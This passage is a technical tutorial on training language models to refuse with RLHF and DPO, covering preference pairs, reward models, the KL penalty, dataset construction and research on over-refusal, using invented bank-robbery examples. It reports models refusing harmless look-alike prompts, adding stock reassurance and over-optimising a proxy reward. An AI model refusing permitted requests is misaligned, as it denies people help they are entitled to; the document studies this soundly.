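# Using RLHF and DPO for safety behaviour: refusals in preference data and the role of the KL penalty

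## Preference pairs, reward models, DPO and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO) train a language model on comparisons between responses. Developers use them to improve tone, format and usefulness, and to teach a model which requests to decline. Each comparison is a *preference pair*, a prompt with two responses, one of which a person or another model has labelled as better.

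Suppose a prompt asks for help planning a bank robbery. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) mentions this among the harmful goals that crowdworkers pursued while trying to provoke bad responses from Anthropic's models. The model writes two responses. One declines, gives a one-sentence reason and offers to talk about debt advice instead. The other gives a plan that covers which branch to rob, at what time of day and who drives. The labeller marks the refusal as better. The prompt is usually written as $x$, the preferred response as $y_w$ (for "winner") and the rejected one as $y_l$ (for "loser").

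A *refusal* is any response that declines to give what the user asked for, with or without an explanation or an alternative. The robbery plan is a case of *harmful compliance*. *Over-refusal* is a refusal of a harmless request, often one that resembles a harmful request, such as a student's question about why bank robberies have become rarer. Since harmful compliance can only occur on harmful prompts and over-refusal only on harmless ones, a single refusal rate over a mixture of the two means very little. For harmful prompts, evaluators often report the *unsafe rate*, the share of responses that a judge marks as giving harmful help. The unsafe rate and the refusal rate need not add up to 100%, because a model could answer the robbery prompt with general remarks about bank security, which would be neither a refusal nor much help with a robbery.

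Bai and colleagues saw something close to over-refusal early in their project. Many of the models they trained gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers suspected that a reply like "I can't answer that" is enough to score very well on harmful prompts, and is easier to learn than being helpful. The robbery pair alone doesn't prevent this, because a model that refuses everything also ranks that pair correctly.

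### Policy, fine-tuning and reference policy

A language model writes a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of the whole response, $\pi(y \mid x)$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Researchers in reinforcement learning call a rule that assigns probabilities to actions a *policy*, so the model in training is the policy $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable weights.

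Developers usually begin with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses. SFT can teach refusals if the examples contain them. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that SFT raises the probability of particular tokens in a given answer, whereas preference training works on whole responses and includes negative feedback. An SFT example for the robbery prompt would contain only the refusal, while the preference pair also marks the plan as something to avoid.

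Before preference training starts, developers freeze a copy of the model, called the *reference policy*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. They then measure how far the trained policy drifts from it. The reference is usually the SFT model, but it can change between rounds. *Safe RLHF* (2023) used an SFT model as the reference for the first round and the model produced by that round as the reference for the second. If a developer reports only the drift from such a second round, a small figure doesn't show that the model is still close to the SFT model.

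The arithmetic below uses a hypothetical case in which the refusal and the plan are the only possible responses, and the SFT model refuses the robbery prompt 20% of the time.

### From comparisons to scores

RLHF uses the pairs to train a *reward model*, which takes a prompt and a response and gives a score, $r(x,y)$. Some papers, including Bai and colleagues', call it a preference model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a common way to build one, which is to start with the SFT model and add a layer that outputs a single number.

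The labels contain no scores, only choices, so something has to connect the two. The standard link is the Bradley–Terry model, which comes from the statistics of paired comparisons. Under this model, the probability that a labeller prefers one response to another is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

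Suppose the refusal scores 3.0 and the robbery plan scores 1.2 (figures from an exercise in Bista's 2026 textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*). The difference is 1.8, so the predicted chance that a labeller picks the refusal is $1/(1+e^{-1.8})$, or about 86%. If the scores were equal, it would be 50%.

Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices people really made become as probable as possible. For each pair the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of the recorded choice:

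$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

averaged over the dataset. With the scores above the loss is 0.15. Had the reward model given the plan 3.0 and the refusal 1.2, the loss would be 1.95 and the correction much larger.

The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Zhao (2026) proves in *From Approximation to Emergence* that adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to one prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged. Scores of 103.0 and 101.2 would therefore fit the robbery pair just as well. A high score for a refusal has no absolute meaning, and comparing it with the score of a refusal to another prompt can mislead. The label also doesn't show why the labeller preferred a response. The reason might have been the refusal, the politeness or the offer of debt advice, and the reward model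 has to infer it from many other pairs.

Bai and colleagues checked how well the predicted probabilities match people's choices by plotting the accuracy of their reward models against the score difference. Models trained only on helpfulness comparisons followed the logistic curve very closely, while models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were slightly under-confident. The match also became worse at high scores, which is where reinforcement learning pushes the policy.

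For this reason researchers call the learned score a *proxy reward*. It stands in for the *gold reward*, a better measure of quality such as fresh human judgements or a much stronger reward model. *Over-optimisation* occurs when training pushes a policy so far towards the proxy that the quality of its outputs gets worse.

### KL divergence and the RLHF objective

The usual precaution against over-optimisation is to charge the policy for moving away from the reference policy. The charge needs a measure of distance between two probability distributions, and RLHF uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. In words: sample responses from the policy, take for each one the logarithm of how many times more probable it is under the policy than under the reference, and average. In symbols, applying the general definition that *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) states for any two distributions,

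$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If training raises the refusal rate on the robbery prompt from 20% to 60%, the divergence is $0.6\log 3 + 0.4\log 0.5$, or about 0.38 nats. Swapping the two policies gives about 0.33 nats, so their order matters.

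The objective of RLHF is then the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of training prompts and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. The subtracted term is the *KL penalty*, and the coefficient $\beta$ (beta) sets its strength. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety, whereas maximising reward alone could make the policy collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. Neither reason concerns safety, so whether the penalty also protects refusals is a separate question.

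The toy example shows the trade-off. Let $\beta$ be 1.

| Refusal rate on the robbery prompt | Average score | KL divergence (nats) | Score minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (reference policy) | 1.56 | 0 | 1.56 |
| 60% | 2.28 | 0.38 | 1.90 |
| 100% | 3.00 | 1.61 | 1.39 |

A policy that always refuses has the highest score but does worse on the full objective than the reference policy. With a small enough $\beta$, it would do better than the reference policy.

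Nobody can sum over all possible responses, so implementations estimate the penalty from the responses that the policy generates during training. The logarithm of a product is a sum, and the log-ratio of a whole response therefore splits into one term per token. Let $p_t$ be the probability that the policy gave to the token it generated at position $t$, given the prompt and the tokens already written, and let $q_t$ be the probability that the reference policy gives to the same token. The penalty for that token, as Bista sets out, is approximately

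$$\beta\,(\log p_t - \log q_t).$$

The reward model scores only complete responses. In *Safe RLHF*, and in the open-source implementations that *DPO Meets PPO* describes, the score is therefore applied at the last token, while the KL penalty applies to every token. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) uses the same setup.

Suppose the refusal and the plan differ in their first token, and the two models agree on everything after it. When the policy samples the refusal, the first token has a log-ratio of $\log(0.6/0.2)$, about 1.10, and the later tokens have a log-ratio of zero. When it samples the plan, the first token's log-ratio is $\log(0.4/0.8)$, about −0.69, so the KL penalty becomes a small bonus. Single estimates can therefore be negative, but their average, weighted by how often each response occurs, is the 0.38 nats computed above.

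The policy generates text by sampling discrete tokens, so developers cannot simply differentiate the objective and use reinforcement learning instead. The classic choice is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which samples responses, scores them and makes the better ones more probable in small steps. PPO clips each update to keep the policy close to its previous version, and *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* mentions a variant that replaces the clipping with a KL penalty towards that previous version. Newcomers easily confuse clipping and its variant with the KL penalty towards the reference policy. These limits restrict how far the policy moves in each update, but only the penalty towards the reference policy limits how far it moves in total.

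A statement that a model "was trained with a KL penalty" is hard to interpret without the coefficient, the divergence reached and the scale of the rewards. Bai and colleagues, for example, used a coefficient of 0.001, and the divergence was typically below 100 nats, so the penalty usually subtracted less than 0.1 from the reward. They thought the penalty might be entirely unnecessary.

### The optimal policy

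The RLHF objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, the policy that maximises it is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}.$$

The normaliser $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one, so one can say more briefly that $\pi^*(y \mid x)$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. The proof that Rafailov and colleagues give is short. Substituting this definition into the objective for one prompt turns it into

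$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence in the other term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ maximises the objective.

For the robbery prompt, the odds of refusal against compliance under the reference policy are 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. The optimal policy multiplies these odds by $e^{1.8/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, the factor is about 6.05 and the refusal rate rises to 60%, as shown in the middle row of the table. The rate is only 23% with $\beta = 10$, but it reaches 90% with $\beta = 0.5$ and effectively 100% with $\beta = 0.1$. The policy stays near its starting point when $\beta$ is large and concentrates on the highest-scoring response as $\beta$ approaches zero.

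The optimal policy reweights the reference policy's response probabilities, so the final refusal rate depends on the starting rate as well as on the reward. Zhao notes that if the reference policy gives a response zero probability, no reward can raise that probability. Neural language models rarely assign a token zero probability, but the probability of a whole response can still be extremely small. PPO training only approximates the optimal policy.

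### Direct preference optimization

DPO uses the same solution backwards. The derivation, due to Rafailov and colleagues, takes three steps. First, write $\rho^*(y)$ for the ratio $\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, that is, how many times more probable a response is under the optimal policy than under the reference. Taking logarithms of the formula for the optimal policy and solving for the reward gives

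$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \rho^*(y) + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Next, subtract the reward of the rejected response from that of the preferred one. Both belong to the same prompt, so the term $\beta \log Z(x)$, which nobody can compute in practice, cancels:

$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta \log \rho^*(y_w) - \beta \log \rho^*(y_l).$$

Finally, put this difference into the Bradley–Terry model, write the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, so that the ratio becomes $\rho_\theta(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, and take the negative logarithm as for the reward model. The result is the DPO loss:

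$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l) \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{pref}}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_\theta(y_w) - \beta \log \rho_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_{\text{pref}}$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. Each pair has a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. The ratio $\rho_\theta$ is the probability of a response under the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, divided by its probability under the frozen reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$; $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ is the coefficient from the KL penalty. The quantity $\beta\log\rho_\theta(y)$ takes the place of the reward model's score and is usually called the *implicit reward*. It is also a sum over tokens, which recent variants such as *Se-DPO* (2026) build on.

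At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss on the robbery pair is $\log 2$, or 0.69. The model's 20% refusal rate doesn't affect this initial loss, because DPO measures the *change* in relative odds since the reference. Once the refusal rate has reached 60%, the refusal has a log-ratio of 1.10 and the plan has −0.69. With $\beta = 1$ the implicit reward gap is 1.79, close to the explicit reward model's 1.8, and the predicted preference for the refusal is again 86%. With $\beta = 0.1$ the same policy has a gap of only 0.18 and the loss is still 0.61, so training keeps raising the odds of refusal. In DPO, as in RLHF, a smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the reference. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for one summarisation task.

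Each training step raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The step is weighted, and the weight is largest when the implicit rewards rank the rejected response above the preferred one. For the robbery pair with $\beta = 1$, the weight falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.14 at a refusal rate of 60%. Without this weighting, training could cause the model to degenerate.

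DPO needs no separate reward model and generates no text during training. A developer needs only the pairs, the policy and the frozen reference. But the loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, and it covers only the responses in the dataset. The probability of the refusal can even fall while the loss improves, provided that the probability of the plan falls faster, an effect known as *likelihood displacement*. (In the two-response toy this cannot happen. In a real model the lost probability goes to other responses.)

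The original experiments compared the methods mainly on quality. In a task of continuing film reviews with positive sentiment, where a classifier supplied the true reward, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO achieved more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence. In summarisation, GPT-4 rated DPO's output above human-written references about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. The largest models had 6 billion parameters. A dialogue experiment used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, but GPT-4 judged the responses only for helpfulness, so the results do not show how DPO affects refusals. Bista also cites later work in which carefully tuned PPO matched or beat DPO on harder tasks.

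### RLHF and DPO in current post-training

*Post-training* is everything developers do to a model after its initial training on large amounts of text. Lambert, in an edition dated November 2026, divides it into three kinds of optimisation: supervised fine-tuning, preference fine-tuning (which includes both RLHF and DPO) and *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), which rewards a model for answers that a program can check automatically, as in mathematics and code. RLHF attracted much of the field's interest in early 2023, but Lambert writes that it "is now just one piece of post-training". DPO was published in May 2023 and became popular later that year, after developers found that it needed lower learning rates. Variants of it dominated open research through 2024. Since then, most of the innovation has moved to RLVR and the training of reasoning models.

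The computing budget has moved the same way. Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek R1, the Chinese model that made RLVR widely known, took 147,000 GPU hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million used to pretrain its base model. Lambert reports that by 2026 a single experimental run in research on scaling reinforcement learning can take between 10,000 and 100,000 GPU hours, and that the share of computing power going to such training keeps growing. Where RLVR comes after preference training, a refusal learned from pairs like the robbery one has to persist through long optimisation for rewards that depend only on whether a sum or a program is correct.

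## Building preference pairs that teach a model when to refuse

Every refusal a model learns from preference data results from decisions by whoever built the dataset. The builder chooses the prompts, obtains at least two candidate responses to each, finds human or automated labelers, and decides what kind of response they should prefer.

### Prompts and candidate responses

Before collecting prompts, the builder needs to decide what the model should decline. *Cannot or Should Not?* (Von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) separates refusals of things a model *should not* do from refusals of things it *cannot* do, such as answering a question that has no known answer. Both kinds may read "I can't help with that", so mixing them in one dataset obscures which requests are harmful.

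Prompts can come from people, models or existing conversations. People who try to provoke a model find weaknesses that its developers missed, but they work slowly. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used 42,496 harmful prompts written by people and another 140,335 that a model wrote after seeing a few examples. Generated prompts are quick to produce but probably stay close to the examples. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI gathered about 6,700 conversations with the help of a classifier that flags unsafe content, and deliberately included harmless requests. Filtering this way is fast but carries the classifier's errors into the data.

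The simplest way to get responses is to sample them from the model being trained, so that the labels compare texts the policy actually produces. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues used the same model to write the pairs and to start reinforcement learning, because they suspected that the match would help. In earlier work at Anthropic, Bai and colleagues had trained reward models only on model-written responses. When they tested a human-written pair, the reward models scored a polished but subtly wrong account of American presidential elections much higher than an honest "I don't know". The researchers thought the error might have occurred because the reward models had not been trained on human-written responses.

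However, if a model never writes good refusals, its samples can't provide one for a preference pair. Mu and colleagues therefore had a model write responses with specified qualities. For a prompt that called for a refusal, it wrote one ideal refusal, two refusals with randomly chosen faults (such as judgemental language) and one response containing the forbidden content. Automatic checks tested whether each response had the intended qualities, and the model tried again if it did not. This method makes clear what each comparison is meant to teach, but some of the responses may be unlike anything the policy would write.

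### Human labels without a definition of harm

In Bai and colleagues' 2022 dataset, the meaning of a preference label depends on the question labellers were answering. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two responses at each turn, and the conversation continued from their choice. They chose the more helpful response in helpfulness conversations and the more harmful one in *red-teaming* conversations, where they tried to provoke harmful behaviour. The base set contained 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 from red-teaming, with about four per conversation.

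Bai and colleagues gave the workers no written definition of harm and let them follow their own intuitions, hoping that a large and varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller, carefully checked one. They selected workers for the quality of their writing and did not filter them by how well they labelled. When the researchers later labelled about 320 of the comparisons themselves, they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

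Choosing the more harmful response still produces a usable pair, since the other response becomes $y_w$, but it causes problems from the next turn on. Suppose the worker asks for help with a bank robbery, and the model offers a refusal and a plan. The worker picks the plan, so the conversation continues with an assistant that has already agreed to help. Two turns later, both candidates may be bad, and the "preferred" one is only less bad. Bai and colleagues explain that, beyond the first turn, their models learned only what to avoid, not what a sophisticated response to a harmful request might look like.

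Short refusals scored highly, so the policy's harmlessness scores rose to the upper end of the range in the comparison data, where the reward model had few training examples. The researchers had hoped for a "hostage negotiator", a model that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps tries to talk the person out of it, but few of their pairs included such a response as the preferred one.

They chose this design because it let workers exploit a model's weaknesses fully, which was useful for their separate research on harmful behaviour. But they advised anyone training a harmless model to have workers mostly choose the responses that move the conversation in a better direction. They planned to collect such data, with workers picking the best possible response. In early trials, however, workers who were trying to provoke harm found it confusing to reward the least harmful reply, and they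 often made mistakes. Having different people write the prompts and choose the replies might avoid this.

### Labels from written principles

*Constitutional AI*, also from Anthropic, replaced the human harm labels with a model's judgements. The only human input on harm was 16 short principles and a few worked examples.

The method begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A model trained only for helpfulness answers a harmful prompt, usually in a harmful way. The researchers then instruct it to criticise its answer and rewrite it without the harmful content. They repeat this for four rounds per prompt, drawing a principle at random each time. A pretrained model then learns to imitate the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones. Skipping the criticism lowered the harmlessness scores of small models but made little difference to large ones.

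The resulting model then generates two responses to each of the 182,831 harmful prompts. A separate *feedback model* receives the conversation, one principle and the two responses, marked (A) and (B). One principle is to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...". The label consists of the probabilities the feedback model assigns to the two letters, rescaled to add up to one, such as 0.7 for (A) and 0.3 for (B).

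Such a *soft label* changes what the reward model learns. Let $p$ be the label for the first response and $\Delta$ the difference between the two scores. The loss for the pair becomes

$$-p\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta),$$

which is smallest when $\Delta = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. A label of 0.7 asks for a gap of 0.85. A hard label of 1 has no such stopping point, and the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues found that soft labels worked much better than hard ones. When they let the feedback model reason step by step before answering, its probabilities came out close to 0 or 1, so they limited them to the range from 0.4 to 0.6. That holds the target gap to 0.41 at most. Without the limit, the trained models gave more extreme responses.

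The researchers combined these comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, trained a reward model and ran reinforcement learning as usual. At a given level of helpfulness, crowdworkers judged the resulting models less harmful than models trained on human harm labels. The new models also almost never evaded a question. Part of this advantage may come from a change in instructions. The researchers had asked the workers who produced the old harm labels only about harm, and those workers had rewarded evasive answers. The workers who judged the finished models were told to prefer an explanation to an evasion when both were equally harmless. The experiment therefore can't isolate the effect of replacing human labellers with a model.

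Too much training again made the models overreact. They became overly harsh, or added stock reassurance ("you are valid, valued, and cared for") to most answers to red-teaming prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help. A developer can do that in minutes, whereas changing crowdworkers' instructions means collecting new labels. Written principles also make the policy readable, but von Recum and colleagues point out that words like "toxic" and "dangerous" are imprecise, so what they cover depends on how the feedback model interprets them.

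### Labels from explicit rules

Mu and colleagues wanted more precision. In one of their experiments on requests about self-harm, some annotators favoured responses that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help people in other countries. Correcting such a habit often requires relabelling the data.

The *rule-based rewards* method starts with two policies. A content policy sorts requests into categories, and a behaviour policy assigns each category a response type. Requests for criminal advice should get a *hard refusal*, which is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. Requests for methods of self-harm should get a *soft refusal* that acknowledges the person's emotional state. The model should comply with harmless requests, even borderline ones, such as requests to classify a hateful text.

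The researchers then break the desired behaviour into yes-or-no *propositions*, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response criticises the user's values". Rules rank responses by which propositions are true. For the robbery prompt, a refusal without judgemental language ranks above a refusal with it, and both rank above a robbery plan. A language model acting as grader estimates the probability that each proposition is true. Mu and colleagues tuned the grader's instructions on 518 responses that they had labelled by hand. The largest grader judged about 94% of propositions correctly, and the smallest only 44%.

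Finally, the grader's estimates become part of the reward:

$$R_{\text{tot}}(x,y) = r(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y).$$

Here $r$ is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, each $\phi_i$ is a probability derived from the grader, and each $w_i$ is a weight that the method has to find. It does so with pairs that the rules have ranked, by minimising

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_l) - R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_w)\big).$$

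The loss reaches zero once the better response scores at least 1 higher than the worse one. Suppose the helpfulness model gives a polite refusal 1.8 and a scolding one 2.0. To bring the loss to zero, the rules have to raise the polite refusal's score by at least 1.2 relative to the scolding one's. There are only about two dozen weights, so fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and around 300 prompts per category were enough.

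Reinforcement learning uses this total directly, so a reward model doesn't have to learn the rules from examples. For comparison, Mu and colleagues trained a model on labels from annotators who knew both policies well and rated four responses per prompt from 1 to 7. Researchers on the team then judged the finished models without knowing which was which. The model trained on human labels produced no disallowed content but refused about 15% of harmless prompts. The model trained with rule-based rewards produced disallowed content in 2.7% of responses and refused 3% of harmless prompts. For a model trained only for helpfulness, these rates were 6.4% and 1.9%. Compared with human labels, the rules greatly reduced over-refusal with a small loss of safety, and whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the harm in question. The method also needs behaviour that a grader can check, such as whether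 a response contains an apology, so it is harder to apply to something like the quality of an essay.

### What the preferred response looks like

A labeller can reward a flat refusal, a refusal with an explanation, or an answer that gives only the safe part of what the user asked for. Flat refusals are short, easy to check, and leave little room for moralizing or revealing harmful information, so they suit requests with an obvious harmful purpose. An explanation tells the user what the model's limits are. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues also valued explanations because intensive safety training might otherwise produce a model that refuses to be helpful.

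Both kinds of refusal have difficulty with *dual-use* requests, which may serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's o3 for the electrical details needed to ignite a pyrotechnic compound from a distance. o3 answered fully when the request was worded like an engineering exercise, but flatly refused a slightly blunter request for the same information. They attribute this to training that had focused on the user's apparent intent rather than on whether the content of the answer was dangerous.

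Their alternative, *safe completions*, begins with SFT on examples in which a reasoning model consults the written safety policy and chooses among three kinds of response: a direct answer, general guidance without operational detail, or a refusal with a reason and an alternative. Reinforcement learning then scores each response for safety, $s$, and helpfulness, $h$, both between 0 and 1, and uses the product as the reward:

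$$r = h \cdot s.$$

Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a useful alternative. In a made-up example for the robbery prompt, the full plan has $h = 1$ and $s = 0$, so multiplying the two gives it a total of 0. A flat refusal with $h = 0.1$ and $s = 1$ gets 0.1, while a refusal with good debt advice might get 0.5. Adding the scores would instead give the plan 1 and the flat refusal 1.1, and the plan would rank higher if its safety score were just above 0.1. Yuan and colleagues use the product as a reward, but a builder of preference pairs can use the same ranking.

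They tested the approach on two models whose training differed only in the safety method, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. Safe completions made answers to dual-use prompts safer, while safety on benign and malicious prompts stayed similar. On malicious prompts, the average helpfulness of safe responses rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. Some of that rise comes from the scale, which by definition gives a flat refusal the lowest score. Human ratings are better evidence. Reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy compared the two models' answers to prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%.

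On malicious prompts about illicit activity, the safe-completion model was slightly less safe than the refusal-trained one, but its failures tended to be milder, and reviewers gave the lowest safety rating to a third fewer of its responses. Under the policy, the model should still refuse if a user states an intention to do harm, politely declining to give even general information that it would give someone else.

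Published specifications now allow for both kinds of response. In the October edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) tells its assistant to follow instructions except in categories "that require refusal or safe completion". Some researchers prefer to keep the refusal boundary and add explanations and constructive help, as *ALTSTEER* (2026) aims to do. "Prefer the refusal" is therefore too crude an instruction for labellers, who need to know which kind of response to prefer for each category of request.

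### Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones

A preference set in which refusals nearly always win teaches a model to refuse, however good those refusals are. When Mu and colleagues trained a model using their human labels, it refused every harmless prompt in their evaluation set after the first round of PPO. They had asked annotators for varied responses, but only a third of the harmless prompts came with a refusal marked as worse, so refusals appeared as good examples three times as often as bad ones. On harmless prompts, the reward model scored refusals almost as high as helpful answers, even though safety comparisons made up only 1% of its training data. The researchers then replaced one of the weaker responses to every harmless prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50. The next model no longer refused everything, though it still refused 15% of harmless prompts in the comparison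 above.

Two studies from 2026 explain why the harmless prompts should resemble the harmful ones. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, ask how training on one prompt, $x$, changes a model's response to another, $x'$. To a first approximation,

$$\Delta P(y \mid x') \propto K(x', x),$$

where $K$ measures how far the two prompts' gradients point in the same direction. A gradient shows how the model's output for a prompt would change with each of its weights. If two prompts depend on the weights in similar ways, an update that makes refusal more likely for one also makes it more likely for the other.

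Lu and colleagues trained three models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The two larger models responded safely to more than 90% of harmful test prompts, but the models also refused over 20% of harmless look-alikes. Ordinary training did not teach the model to tell harmful prompts from look-alikes. In samples of 25 prompts of each kind, the gradient similarity between the two started high and stayed high throughout training.

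Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, tested whether a model refuses harmless prompts more often when they resemble the harmful prompts used in training. They had GPT-4o remove only the harmful part of those training prompts. For example, a request for ways to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about opening it legally and securely. They then rewrote these prompts to be less and less like the originals. After SFT on a mixture of refusals and ordinary answers, an "uncensored" version of Llama 3 refused 71% of the closest prompts and 45% of the most distant ones, up from less than 4% of each before training.

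The same edited prompts served as a remedy when paired with helpful answers. Xue and colleagues compared 248 of these pairs with about 22,000 general-purpose examples from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset. The table shows the results for SFT on the same Llama model.

| Harmless data used alongside the refusals | Difficult look-alikes refused | Maths problems refused | Harmful prompts not refused |
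|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (model before training) | 16.8% | 0% | 85.7% |
| About 22,000 general examples | 99.9% | 95.8% | 1.4% |
| 248 matched examples | 59.2% | 1.0% | 8.0% |

The matched examples worked far better with about a ninetieth of the data, but the model still refused most of the difficult look-alikes and refused fewer harmful prompts. The researchers detected refusals by searching for key phrases, so all these figures are approximate. Reinforcement learning with a rule-based reward gave a similar pattern. The model refused 98% of the difficult look-alikes when trained with the general examples and 57% with the matched ones, even though the objective included a KL penalty.

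How closely look-alikes match the harmful prompts in training probably matters more than the number of examples. Lu and colleagues added look-alikes from a public test set to their SFT data. On a separate benchmark, the share of harmless prompts answered rose from 34% to 53% for one model, stayed at 59% for another and fell slightly for the third. They then tried an extra training stage that pushes the model's internal representations of harmful prompts and look-alikes apart. This raised all three models to between 71% and 85%, though they lost some general knowledge. The look-alikes from the public set had no particular connection to the harmful prompts in training, whereas Xue and colleagues derived theirs directly from those prompts. When Xue and colleagues used looser rewrites as the harmless data, refusals of everyday requests rose from 21% to between 55% and 60%.

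Most of these experiments used SFT, and none used preference pairs. The gradient argument also applies to RLHF and DPO, because they change shared weights too, but the percentages may differ. With pairs, a builder can also mark the unwanted refusal as the losing response.

*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a low-effort way to get answers to harmless prompts that look like attacks, by sampling four responses to each prompt and keeping one that is not a refusal. An 8-billion-parameter model refused 17.5% of the time, and 91% of the prompts yielded a usable answer, whereas nearly all would have if refusals had been spread randomly across prompts. The model refused some prompts all four times, and those prompts account for about half of its refusals. The method discards them, so a builder should find answers to them elsewhere.

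### Four worked pairs

The following pairs are invented, and all concern bank robbery, so the topic alone can't tell the model what to do.

| Prompt | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Help me plan a bank robbery. | Declines, gives a reason and offers to talk about debt advice | Gives a plan with a branch, a time and a driver |
| Why have bank robberies become rarer? | Discusses possible causes, such as better security and less cash in branches | "I can't help with questions about bank robbery." |
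| How do robbers choose which branch to rob? | Gives a broad overview of well-known risk factors and how banks reduce them | Gives a checklist for comparing branches and timing a visit |
| Help me plan a bank robbery. | Declines briefly and politely, with an alternative | Declines, and calls the user a disgrace |

The pair in the first row trains the model to prefer a refusal over harmful help with a clearly harmful request, but a model that refuses any request containing the word "robbery" would also get this pair right.

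The harmless look-alike in the second row discourages both that shortcut and refusing everything. It has the same subject as the first prompt but the opposite ranking, so the reward model has to learn what distinguishes the two requests.

The third request is ambiguous because a novelist, a branch manager or a robber could ask it. This pair teaches the model how much detail to give. Yuan and colleagues describe a similar rule, under which a model may answer questions about car thieves' methods only with a broad overview of commonly known ones. Neither response is a refusal, so the pair doesn't show whether the overview is better than declining. A second pair for the same prompt, with a flat refusal as the rejected response, would show that it is.

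The pair in the last row teaches the model how to refuse but not when, because both responses are refusals. A dataset with many such pairs can seem rich in safety data while providing little information about which requests to refuse. Training on these pairs with DPO can even make refusals less likely, through likelihood displacement.

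## Checking what a preference dataset teaches about refusal

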